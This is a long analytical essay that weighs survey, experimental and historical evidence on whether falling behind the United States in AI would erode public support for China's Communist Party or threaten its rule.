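The longest independent survey series comes from Harvard's Ash Center. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports eight waves between 2003 and 2016, in which a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face in cities, towns and villages. Respondents rated each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the share who chose 3 or 4.

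| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Provincial | 75% | 89% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| County | 52% | 75% | 72% | 63% | 74% |
| Township | 44% | 62% | 64% | 55% | 70% |

Cunningham and colleagues stress that satisfaction rose at every level of government between 2003 and 2016, but for the central, provincial and county governments, all of the increase had happened by 2009, during the boom. The overall rise therefore doesn't show that support increases as growth slows. Over the next seven years, as official growth fell from above 9% to below 7%, satisfaction fell by about three points for the central government and more than seven for provincial governments, and only township governments gained. The share of people "very satisfied" with the central government fell from 45% to 32%.

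Support held up well in the early slowdown but did not keep rising. If slower growth caused the entire three-point drop in satisfaction with the central government, each percentage point of lost growth lowered it by about one point. At that rate, an AI lag that took 0.4 points off growth would reduce satisfaction by less than half a point, which no survey could detect. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from 2011, satisfaction with the central government rose slightly.

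Other surveys from the period also show little distress. Growth fell to 7.3% in 2014, but most people in a 2015 poll called their own economic situation "somewhat good", according to ChinaFile's *What's China's Mood Under Xi?* The share who considered the wealth gap a very big problem had fallen from 48% to 33% in two years.

The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* objects that the Ash Center's figures may not reflect performance. Fear and propaganda may well have raised them. But respondents criticised officials when they had reason to. In July 2011 a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou caused widespread outrage, and corruption scandals at the central bank and the Chinese Red Cross drew heavy coverage. That autumn 55% of respondents described local officials as unclean. By 2016, after Xi's anti-corruption campaign had punished more than 100,000 officials, only 29%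 did. If respondents had just been reciting approved answers, their answers would not have changed so much.

### After the property slump

The years since 2021 are a harsher test, because many households lost wealth as house prices fell, and jobs became harder to find. The most useful evidence comes from surveys begun by the sociologist Martin Whyte. In 2004, he and colleagues at Peking University surveyed about 3,300 people in person on inequality and their own prospects, and they repeated the questions with slightly smaller samples in 2009 and 2014. In 2023, Whyte, Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky asked about 33,000 people the same questions in three online rounds. The survey figures in the table below come from the BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy*, and the last row averages official growth over the five years ending with each survey.

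| | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family better off than five years earlier | nearly 60% | 72.4% | 76.5% | 38.8% |
| Expect improvement in the next five years | nearly 60% | 68.8% | 73% | about 47% |
| Average official growth | 9.2% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

Average growth fell by almost three percentage points between 2009 and 2014, yet more families reported doing better. Between 2014 and 2023 growth fell by somewhat under four points, and the share doing better halved. The national growth rate therefore explains little by itself. When the economy was growing at 8%, most families still saw their lives improve. By 2023 families had been through the pandemic, strict lockdowns, pay cuts and a property crash, and many saw no improvement.

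Respondents' views on why some people are poor had also changed. In the three earlier surveys, they mainly blamed lack of ability, lack of effort and low education, while unequal opportunity ranked fifth and an unfair economic structure ninth. In 2023, unequal opportunity rose to first and an unfair economic structure to third, Mazzocco and Kennedy report in *Is It Me or the Economic System?*. To explain why others are rich, respondents now cited connections and a privileged upbringing ahead of talent and hard work. The share who agreed that effort is always rewarded in China fell from 62% in 2004 to 28% in 2023, when 31% disagreed, according to Iowa Public Radio (2024).

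These surveys are the best evidence that bad economic times hurt the party politically in China. The BBC quotes the researchers as writing that the slowdown has begun to undermine the legitimacy the party built up over decades of growth. But the surveys asked about the economic system, and someone who calls it unfair may blame local officials, employers or rich families rather than the party. In their journal article, *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, Whyte and colleagues see no imminent threat to political stability, but they expect the public to be more sceptical when the party asks for sacrifices.

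The switch from interviews at home to an online app may have exaggerated the change. People can be franker when no interviewer is watching, and the online sample missed people unwilling to speak their minds. It also left out Xinjiang and parts of Tibet. But the share of people who said their families were doing better fell by 38 points, which is larger than any gap that list experiments have found on far more sensitive questions. Most of the drop is probably real, though 2023 was an unusually bad time to ask, only months after China lifted its lockdowns.

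A later survey found the public much happier with the economy. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, reports a telephone poll of 1,002 adults, conducted between April and June 2025 for two American organisations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. In the poll, 84% called China's economic conditions good, 61% said the economy had improved over the past year, and 69% expected it to improve over the next. Among the 16% who called conditions bad, a third named youth unemployment as the biggest influence on the economy. Those who called conditions good most often named American restrictions.

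The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Whyte and colleagues asked people about their own families, while the most optimistic answers in 2025 were about the national economy, where the party's preferred answer is well known. When the 2025 interviewers asked about personal finances, only 43% expected to be better off in a year, and half expected no change. That is close to the 47% who said in 2023 that they expected improvement over the next five years. Among people without a high school diploma, only 27% expected to be better off, and a quarter were struggling to buy necessities.

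There is little systematic evidence from 2026. *經濟慘到忍不住了！中國年輕人看不到未來 網路「悲觀反諷」全面爆發* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, relays foreign press reports that pessimistic and ironic posts are spreading on Chinese social media despite Beijing's long effort to promote "positive energy". Posts are a poor sample of the public, and censors delete many of them. *China’s Vibe Shift* (Gao, 2026) describes changes in behaviour, which are harder to fake. Some young Chinese are moving to smaller cities or taking up manual work because they no longer believe that hard work and talent lead to success.

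None of this measures support for the party itself. The Ash Center's published series ends in 2016, and the list experiments in the table all predate the property slump. The slump has clearly made people less confident in their own prospects and in the fairness of the economy, but its effect on support for the party is unknown. Truex, writing in early 2025, thinks that the party still has broad support that could help it survive an economic crisis, and that Xi's policies are less popular than the system. If support has fallen substantially since 2021, existing surveys would probably not show it.

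### Which results people reward

Truex reports that growth in a person's own income has a particularly important effect on their support for the regime. This fits Whyte's surveys, in which people's outlook followed their families' fortunes more closely than it followed GDP. Moxi, a former psychiatrist who left a high-pressure job, told the BBC, "There's a big difference between China doing well, and Chinese people doing well."

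Public services also matter, particularly for views of local government. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of Chinese people with health insurance rose from 43% to 95%. Between 2005 and 2011, the share of villagers without any of six basic insurance and welfare programmes fell from 58% to 13%. Cunningham and colleagues found that satisfaction rose most among the people these reforms were meant to help. On the four-point scale, poorer rural residents' rating of their township government rose by 0.76 between 2003 and 2016, compared with 0.42 for richer ones. Satisfaction was higher where local governments spent more of their budgets on education, health and welfare, where roads were better, and where the income gap between city and countryside was smaller. After the researchers controlled for these three factors, most of the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor, and between coastal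 and inland regions, disappeared.

That result is a correlation across places, so it can't prove that services caused the satisfaction. But it is hard to explain by fear, because fear would have had to grow most in the places that received new clinics and pensions. The response to the anti-corruption campaign suggests that honest government also matters. Fairness matters too, since people who once accepted large income gaps grew less tolerant of them after they stopped expecting to get ahead themselves.

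People may also accept economic losses for a national cause. In a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* found support for retaliating against new American tariffs or export sanctions even if this harmed China's economy. Respondents gave up nothing by saying this, and they may feel differently after losing a job. Their answers are still some evidence against the idea that the public judges the party mainly by growth, especially when a foreign government's restrictions cause the loss.

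A defender of the strategists' argument could reply that most of these results depend on growth in the end, because growth creates jobs and raises the taxes that pay for health insurance. China Digital Times quotes research that credits growth with helping to revive happiness in China after a turbulent period, by reducing unemployment and funding a new safety net. The reply is sound for a large loss of growth, but how growth is shared can easily matter more to a family than a loss of 0.1 to 0.4 points a year. A loss that small would also leave the government many ways to protect what people care about most, such as spending more on pensions and less on unneeded infrastructure.

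The speed of a slowdown probably matters too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people accustomed to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising, and may blame the government if they stop. Their data on air pollution suggest that such expectations adjust. People judged the air in their city fairly accurately, but their satisfaction with life depended less on how dirty the air was than on whether it was better or worse than usual. If people treat income the same way, the party has more to fear from a sudden shock like the property crash than from the small yearly losses that a lag in AI would normally produce.

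### Judging officials by more than GDP

The party has been reducing its dependence on growth. For decades, local officials earned promotion through fast GDP growth and impressive construction projects. In February 2026 the party began a campaign, planned to last until July, to teach them a "correct view of performance". According to ORCA, an Indian research group, the party is telling officials to aim for social welfare, lasting results and political loyalty, and it treats falsified data and vanity projects as failures of government. Beijing sent guidance groups to provinces, ministries, banks and universities to enforce the campaign. Local governments must collect complaints and opinions from residents, and officials must list problems and set deadlines for solving them.

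ORCA reads the campaign as an admission that rapid growth and construction can no longer sustain the party's legitimacy. The Economist's *Does a crummy economy threaten China's social contract?* (2026) likewise says the party's quest for legitimacy is "about much more than growth". This shift weakens the strategists' mechanism, because a party that has lowered expectations of growth loses less when growth disappoints. But the shift is incomplete. Beijing still sets a national growth target every year, and it stopped publishing youth unemployment figures for several months in 2023 after they reached a record, which suggests it still worries about economic disappointment.

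The new standards may also change little in practice. ORCA warns that officials may stage consultations and report welfare gains selectively, much as they once inflated GDP figures. Local governments also provide most of the services people judge them by, but welfare is expensive and the property slump has left many of them short of money.

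## Whether people in China would notice the gap and blame the party

If people in China judge their government by how the country compares with the United States, a lag in AI could reduce support for the party even without slowing growth. For that to happen, they would have to know that Chinese models are behind, care about it, and blame the party for it.

### What people know about the gap

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people in China which country leads in AI. In polls elsewhere, many people say China does. In a June survey of American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 36% said China was more advanced and only 12% said the United States, Seth and Quaggin report in the South China Morning Post. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and the prevailing view in 11 of those countries was that China led, according to The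 Next Web. If Americans don't notice their own country's lead, people in China probably don't see it clearly either, since the leading American companies don't offer their chatbots there.

*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports an Edelman poll in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and 39% in Germany. People who trust AI are presumably fairly content with the AI they have, whatever its international rank. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, found in spring 2025 that the public was confident of China's status as a global power. An overwhelming majority wanted China to play a leading role in the world, but people disagreed over whether it should share that role or dominate.

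State media encourage this confidence. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026) said many in the industry believed the six-to-12-month gap with the United States had largely closed. Independent estimates still put the gap at several months. The article also warned against judging China's progress by isolated benchmark scores and praised the range of Chinese industries that use AI. State media can claim parity just after a strong Chinese release, then repeat the warning about benchmarks whenever an American company pulls ahead again. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what most Chinese people read.

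A gap becomes obvious when an American product does something that no Chinese product can. In 2022 many in the party believed that China had largely caught up in AI, partly because its companies dominated the market for facial recognition. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's release that November showed otherwise. Baidu's rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, appeared about four months later, and only for invited users. Today's gap is harder to see. Someone who uses a Chinese model to draft a letter has little reason to find out that an American model is better at breaking into corporate networks.

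### Humiliation and pride

The party has given people strong reasons to care about technology. It has long taught that backward countries get beaten. It draws this lesson from the century after 1840, when Britain, other European powers and Japan repeatedly defeated a technologically weaker China. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the idea of technology as the remedy to Kang Youwei, a late 19th-century reformer who thought Europe was strong because of its machines and industry, not its philosophy. Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms after 1978, made science and technology the driver of modernisation.

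The promise of self-reliance is almost as old. China's science plan for 1956 to 1967, described in Liu and Tan's *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026), set 57 major tasks, mostly in defence and basic industry, and aimed to reduce dependence on foreign expertise. State-led research in the Mao era produced nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines. Liu and Tan argue that Chinese political culture treats technological progress as a justification for strong leadership. In 2017 the government added the goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030.

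These promises make failure politically damaging, because a party that claims to have rescued the nation through technology can't easily dismiss a technological defeat. But they don't require China to be first. A country that trails by a few months is not backward in the way imperial China was when it faced European gunboats. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. If so, an American company could get there first without the party breaking a promise.

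Relying on American technology may embarrass the party more than lagging behind it. A Chinese model that is eight months behind but runs on Chinese chips fulfils the promise of self-reliance better than one that is two months behind but depends on American chips and on answers copied from American models. Suddenly losing access to foreign chips could therefore hurt the party's reputation more than a somewhat longer lag, at least if the loss made services visibly worse for Chinese users.

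So far, American restrictions have made Chinese successes look more impressive. The Chinese company DeepSeek released models comparable to leading American ones in December 2024 and January 2025, after more than two years of export controls intended to slow China down. The Ideas Letter quotes a popular Chinese post that called DeepSeek a "demon-revealing mirror" held up to American hegemony, a reference to mirrors in folklore that expose disguised spirits. China's leaders gained confidence too. Singer and Sheehan report that the leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster.

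Kimi K3 produced a similar reaction in 2026, and China Daily picked up the phrase "DeepSeek Moment 2.0" from American media. But there is little systematic evidence on how ordinary people felt about either model. No published survey seems to have measured support for the party just before and after either release, so nobody knows whether pride in a Chinese model raises approval of the government, or for how long.

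A domestic industry close behind the leader probably still gives the party most of the political benefit of leading. Most people will compare this year's Chinese chatbot with last year's, which they have used, and not with an American one they haven't. A strong domestic industry creates companies and founders to celebrate, wherever it ranks. Trailing even has an advantage for propaganda, because each release that narrows the gap is a national event, while staying ahead makes for less of a story. State media can also quote foreigners who believe that China leads, as the polls suggest many do.

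The benefit would shrink if the lag grew so long that people went without whole kinds of product. China was roughly in that position for about two years, between the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It is hard to tell how much the lag hurt the party then, because those years also included the end of the pandemic lockdowns and the worst of the property slump.

### Whom people blame

Even people who know about the gap and resent it may not blame Beijing. They may instead blame the United States, which openly restricts China's access to chips and is already unpopular in China. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) found negative opinions of the United States in two surveys between July 2025 and January 2026. The Carter Center likewise found support for retaliating against new American restrictions.

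Experiments suggest that American pressure makes Chinese people less willing to cooperate with foreigners. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which people reminded of American protectionism supported international trade less than people who got no reminder. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation, the closest available test of how people might react to chip controls, had the same result. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, studied American threats over China's exchange rate and found that coercion can reduce public support for the policy change it is meant to bring about.

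People can turn against foreigners without rallying behind the government. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) compared surveys from before and after the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands and the 2018–2019 trade war with the United States. Hostility to foreigners rose moderately, but general support for the government did not change. According to *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?*, state media's attacks on foreign rivals can increase opposition to democratic reform by making people afraid of liberal government, but they don't necessarily increase support for the party.

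Support for the party stayed the same in both confrontations. That counts against the common warning that American pressure strengthens the party by uniting the country behind it. It also doesn't help the strategists, whose argument depends on support falling.

Support for resisting foreign pressure also has limits. *External coercion and public support* (Yue, 2025) reports a survey experiment begun early in the 2018 trade war. Yue showed respondents hypothetical outcomes in which China either stood firm or backed down, and asked whether they approved of the government's handling. People approved more of standing firm when they thought it improved China's reputation for resolve, and less when they expected it to hurt the economy. In August 2018, the economy had at most a fifth as much weight as reputation. By January 2019, after the trade war had escalated, it had about half as much. Among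 people with friendlier views of the United States, the two counted almost equally.

The same tension appears in a Morning Consult poll of about 1,200 Chinese adults in September 2025. In that poll, 58% supported keeping China's tariffs on American goods. But when told that reducing the tariffs would lower prices, 40% wanted Beijing to reduce them and 35% did not. People encounter tariffs and prices when they shop. A lag in AI harms them less, and less visibly, so opinion about it would probably stay closer to what Yue found in the first months of the trade war, when reputation mattered most.

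Specialists are more likely than the general public to blame Beijing, because they know which of its policies slow Chinese companies down. In April 2023, while China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, regulators proposed that AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, a standard nobody could meet. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese scholars publicly suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The government published much softer rules in July. Singer and Sheehan see a wider pattern in which the party loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If the leadership takes a lag seriously, it may therefore change policy before the public gets angry.

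American policy also affects who gets the blame. Tighter export controls would probably lengthen the lag, but they would also make it easier for the party to blame Washington. If the United States lifted the controls and Chinese companies still fell behind, the party would have a much weaker excuse. Chinese attitudes towards the United States can shift fairly quickly when American policy does. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that they changed after the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs in May 2025.

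### What happens when people learn about foreign countries

Two well-known studies found that people who learned the truth about a richer or more advanced country thought better of their own government, the opposite of what the strategists' argument assumes.

In *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that Chinese people who overestimated living standards abroad had lower opinions of China and its government. In a 2012 online experiment, Huang asked respondents factual questions about conditions in rich countries, particularly the United States. Huang then told a randomly chosen group which answers they had got wrong and gave them the correct figures. Afterwards, everyone rated China's current situation, its prospects and its political system.

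In *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”*, Huang (2021) reports that the corrections raised these ratings by about nine points on a 100-point scale among people who had overestimated foreign prosperity. Their ratings then matched those of people who had been roughly right from the start. Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh also gave foreign news articles to a random selection of the people who had chosen to read them. Reading the articles often improved people's opinion of China, because the Western press described life in the West more realistically than popular Chinese websites did.

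Huang's study supports part of the strategists' argument, since it shows that people in China judge their government against other countries. But correct information helped the government only because people had been too impressed by the West. Huang thinks that many people now make the opposite mistake and overestimate China's power and popularity.

In March 2020, Huang asked more than 2,000 internet users in China to guess what share of people in North America and Western Europe viewed China favourably. A Pew survey had found a median of 35% across countries in those regions. Over 83% of respondents guessed too high, and about 54% guessed above 60%. Learning the true results of the Pew survey and similar polls lowered people's ratings of China by 5.6 points. If people also overestimate Chinese AI, learning that it lags might lower their ratings of China too.

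The 2020 result is the best experimental evidence that comparison with other countries could hurt the party, but the likely damage is small. Suppose a fifth of the public (an invented figure) came across convincing proof that China was behind in AI. If it affected them as much as Huang's corrections did, the average rating would fall by about one point (0.2 × 5.6). The real drop may be smaller, because learning that foreigners dislike your country is more personal than learning that its models score lower on a test. On the other hand, Huang warns that propaganda can raise expectations so high that the truth disappoints. State media that announce parity in AI run that risk each time a new American model comes out.

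The other study, *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009), concerns communist East Germany, where many people could watch West German television and see a much richer country every evening. People who chose to watch may already have held different political views from people who didn't, so Kern and Hainmueller used differences in reception. Hills and distance blocked the signal in most of the Dresden district, where 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts studied. Dresden otherwise resembled the rest of the country, and East Germans very rarely moved house, so few people could have moved to get better reception.

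The method compares average support for the regime in Dresden with support elsewhere, then divides the difference by the share of people whose viewing depended on where they lived, which was 62%. For example, if support were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching would be 0.13 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.21 points.

The data came from an anonymous survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German research institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. Watching West German television increased agreement with three pro-regime statements by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an 11 to 15% increase in support. Entertainment seems to have been the main reason. Viewers were clearly more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also felt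 slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because its news covered unemployment and crime, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is awkward for the strategists, because it suggests that people can watch a richer rival for years without turning against their own government. A lag of several months in AI is a far smaller gap than the one East Germans saw on their screens. But the comparison with China is loose, because West German television entertained its viewers, while news that an American model has beaten a Chinese one entertains few people. A closer equivalent would be Chinese people using American AI themselves, which might make them more content or might show them what they had been missing. China also has plenty of entertainment of its own, so foreign products do less to relieve boredom.

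Contentment did not save the East German government either. About two-thirds of the young people in the survey agreed, largely or fully, that political power was exercised in ways consistent with their views, yet the Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended. Kern later concluded that West German broadcasts had not helped to spread the protests that brought the regime down, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

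## Whether lower support would weaken the party's rule

Approval is a poor guide to how long a government will last. A government can fall soon after a survey finds it popular, as East Germany's did, while others survive for decades after most of their people have stopped believing in them. This is a problem for the final step in the strategists' argument. If a lag in AI reduced support for the party, the loss would matter only if it led someone to challenge the party and improved their chances of winning.

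### Why unpopular governments last

Most people obey their government even if they dislike it, because someone who protests alone risks prison and changes nothing. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, written soon after Iran's 1979 revolution, the political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that a loss of legitimacy is not enough to bring down an authoritarian regime. He later stressed that people also need an organised alternative. A rival party, union or church lets people who share a low opinion of the government act together.

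In a small example from 1965, Poland's ruling party let voters in the smallest rural districts reject official candidates for local councils and nominate their own. Przeworski helped write an analysis that the state published and then denounced almost at once. The analysis found that the new candidates had nearly the same party affiliations as those they replaced, so nobody had used the vote against the regime. The leadership still couldn't accept an institution whose results it did not control, although it sometimes tolerated spontaneous protests.

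China's Communist Party also restricts organized opposition. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) describes a few small approved parties, all subordinate to the Communist Party, and says the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. The authorities have also shut down critical civil society groups, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms around the world. Chinese citizens who lose faith in the party therefore have no organized opposition to join.

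Xavier Marquez (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, goes further and suggests that social scientists stop using legitimacy to explain why governments last. Marquez argues that such explanations hide several, often inconsistent, accounts of why people obey. People may obey out of belief, fear or habit, or because everyone else does.

Slower growth from an AI lag might weaken the loyalty of people who expect the party to make them richer, but it would do little to reduce anyone's fear of the police.

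Even if both arguments are right, support still helps a ruler. Przeworski, in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, criticises other theorists for ignoring how hard autocrats work to provide what people value. Popular governments probably need less policing and can ask for more sacrifice. But a government that loses support can spend more on police, so the loss may make ruling more expensive long before it makes ruling impossible.

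### How hidden discontent becomes revolt

Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) gives the best reason to think that losing support is dangerous for a government even without an organised opposition. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification, so everyone underestimates how many others want change. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can persuade a few more people to show their views, which leads others to do the same, and a government that seemed secure may collapse.

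The process depends on each person's threshold, the number of other people they must see protesting before they join. Suppose a village has eight residents with the thresholds in the first row of the table. The resident with a threshold of 0 starts protesting alone, and the one with a threshold of 1 joins. Everyone else needs to see at least three protesters, so the protest stops at two.

| Case | Thresholds | Average threshold | Final number of protesters |
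|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3.6 | 2 |
| One resident becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Four residents become much bolder | 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

In the second row, one resident's threshold has fallen from 3 to 2. That resident becomes the third protester, the next joins on seeing three, and soon the whole village is protesting. In the third row, the four most cautious residents have become far more willing to protest, but the number of protesters doesn't change. An opinion survey would detect this large change but would probably miss the small one in the second row that caused the revolt.

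Under Kuran's theory, even the tiny loss of support from an AI lag could matter. But strategists can do little planning with the theory, because nobody knows how many others must protest before each person joins in, and any other grievance could have the same effect. Everyone hears about a fire or a crime on the same day, so either is more likely to start a revolt than a slightly lower growth rate.

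Governments can also stop the process early. If police in the second village arrest the resident with a threshold of 0, the next resident sees nobody protesting and stays at home. In October 2022 Peng Lifa hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a Beijing bridge, just before a party congress. The police detained Peng, who later received a nine-year prison sentence, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

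### What economic shocks do to autocracies

If hard times lower people's thresholds, autocracies should change more often after recessions. This is hard to test because political turmoil also causes recessions. Two teams of economists used rainfall and other economic influences that governments do not control to get around this problem. They estimated how much these influences changed income or growth, then checked whether those changes predicted political reform.

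*Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) uses rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to study how growth affects democratic change in 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. It counts a democratic change when a country rises at least three points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). One of its main samples has 118 such changes, or about four for every 100 years that a country spent short of full democracy. In that sample, each percentage point of lost growth raised the chance of democratic change the next year by about 1.4 percentage points. According to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), a severe recession, in which growth per person falls by six percentage points, raises the chance by eight percentage points.

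*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) used rainfall alone to study sub-Saharan Africa from about 1980 to 2004. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.6% a year. Twice as many transitions followed droughts as followed very wet years. Madagascar, for example, moved from autocracy to free elections after a severe drought in 1990.

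A generous reading of these results would support the strategists. Under the high assumption about AI's contribution to growth, a widening lag lowers China's annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points. By Burke and Leigh's estimate, that would raise the yearly chance of democratic change by about half a percentage point (0.4 × 1.4), or perhaps five points over a decade. Under the IMF economists' optimistic estimate of what AI adds to China's growth, the loss is 0.09 points and the yearly chance would rise by about 0.1 points.

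These figures almost certainly exaggerate the danger to China, because both teams studied sharp, temporary shocks and an AI lag would only slow growth. Each team explains its results partly by how much income people lose by protesting. A farmer whose crop has failed or a worker who has lost a job gives up little by going to a demonstration. Brückner and Ciccone add that a temporary crisis gives citizens a reason to demand new institutions at once, since the ruler could take back any lesser concession after the economy recovered. Someone whose pay rises by 4.1% instead of 4.5% would still lose almost as much by missing work, and would have no temporary crisis in which to press for change.

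The countries in the samples are also not much like China. When Burke and Leigh split their sample by income, the effect in the richer half was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even that half included some very poor countries, because the cutoff was an average income of about $765 per person, in 2000 dollars. The estimate for the richer half is too imprecise to rule out a larger effect. Burke and Leigh found almost no effect when they used commodity prices alone, though that estimate is also imprecise.

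Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall in countries with small farm sectors. Rain barely changes income in such countries, so this finding doesn't show that an industrial recession would be harmless. For the same reason, studies of rainfall provide little evidence about an economy like China's.

A three-point rise on the Polity scale can also be a much smaller change than the end of a regime. A ruler might bring it about by allowing more competition for office while staying in power.

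### Who removes autocrats

Autocrats face a greater threat from other members of the elite than from the public. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* separates the problem of controlling the population from the problem of sharing power with the elite. By Svolik's count, about two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of that group, or close to half of all dictators in the period.

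The count covers individual leaders, so it overstates the threat to a ruling party. Insiders who remove a leader often want to preserve the regime. Senior Chinese leaders forced out two general secretaries in a row, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and the party kept its monopoly on power.

Whether mass protest succeeds also depends on insiders, because leaders and security forces decide whether to shoot. In June 1989 China's leaders sent the army against protesters who had occupied central Beijing for weeks, and the army obeyed. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, had opposed using force, so the party survived a split at the top and a mass movement at the same time. That October, East German security forces did not fire on a huge march in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

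Przeworski explains why such splits are rare but can spread quickly. Suppose a faction needs the support of *k* members of the elite to force a change of course. A member who backs it with fewer than *k* − 1 others can expect punishment, while one who stays loyal as *k* others back it ends up on the losing side. Each member's safest choice therefore depends on what the others are about to do. Even if members' interests have stayed the same for years, their behaviour can change overnight once they see a signal that others may be ready to back the faction.

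Przeworski argues that a regime begins to crack when some of its members seek support from people it had excluded from politics. The signals he lists include the approaching death of a leader with no settled successor, an economic crisis, mass unrest and strong foreign pressure for reform.

An AI lag would be a weak signal because it builds up over months, experts disagree about its size, and each new Chinese model appears to reduce it. It could still cause arguments inside the party, such as whether to relax controls on technology companies or to spend more on chips and less on local governments. But those are ordinary policy disputes, which a leader can settle without anyone appealing to the public. There seems to be no published evidence that AI has divided China's leadership. American export controls may even reduce such disputes, because an official who blames Xi for the lag risks appearing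 to excuse a foreign adversary.

A sudden and very damaging failure would be more dangerous for the party, especially if Xi had personally staked a lot on success. Even then, insiders might replace Xi with someone more competent at running the same system.

Xi's succession is a more likely cause of division. Without a presidential term limit, he has no fixed date to step down. Truex thinks a leader who steers China towards moderate reform may have an opening after Xi, because many high-status citizens would like a more open country. A lag in AI might give such a leader another argument for reform. Truex also cautions American policymakers against treating regime change as a plausible goal.

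Dividing the elite could also lead Xi to tighten control, the opposite of what strategists want. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated leaders' risks of facing a revolution or a coup, then compared them with how the leaders changed political institutions. They argue that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and concentrate power when the elite is. If a lag in AI mostly angered generals, officials and technology executives, Xi might respond with more purges.

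### Regimes born in revolution

China's party took power by winning a civil war, and regimes with violent revolutionary origins are unusually hard to bring down. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way counted 20 such regimes since 1900. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, which opens their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, they report that 71% lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes. The association holds after they control for growth, income, oil wealth and the type of regime. Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022) quotes their finding that the yearly rate of breakdown among revolutionary regimes was barely a fifth of the rate among others.

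In *Beyond Patronage*, Levitsky and Way (2012) argue that solidarity and discipline from a long, violent struggle matter more to a ruling party's cohesion than members' access to jobs, money and influence. Many scholars think these rewards hold ruling parties together, but Levitsky and Way argue that they may not keep members loyal in a crisis, when the party might no longer be able to deliver them. Revolutionary governments also tend to face military threats early on, and respond by building cohesive parties and strong security forces.

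If they are right, growth matters less to the party's survival than the strategists assume. The party has survived a far worse economic failure than a lag in AI could cause. Its policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and no rival came close to taking power.

By a rough calculation, a small increase in risk would only slightly reduce a regime's chance of survival. A 71% chance of lasting 30 years implies a yearly breakdown rate of about 1.1%, which gives a regime an 80% chance of surviving another 20 years. If an AI lag raised the yearly risk by a tenth (an invented figure), that chance would fall to 78%. If it raised the risk by half, an increase the evidence doesn't suggest, the chance would still be 71%.

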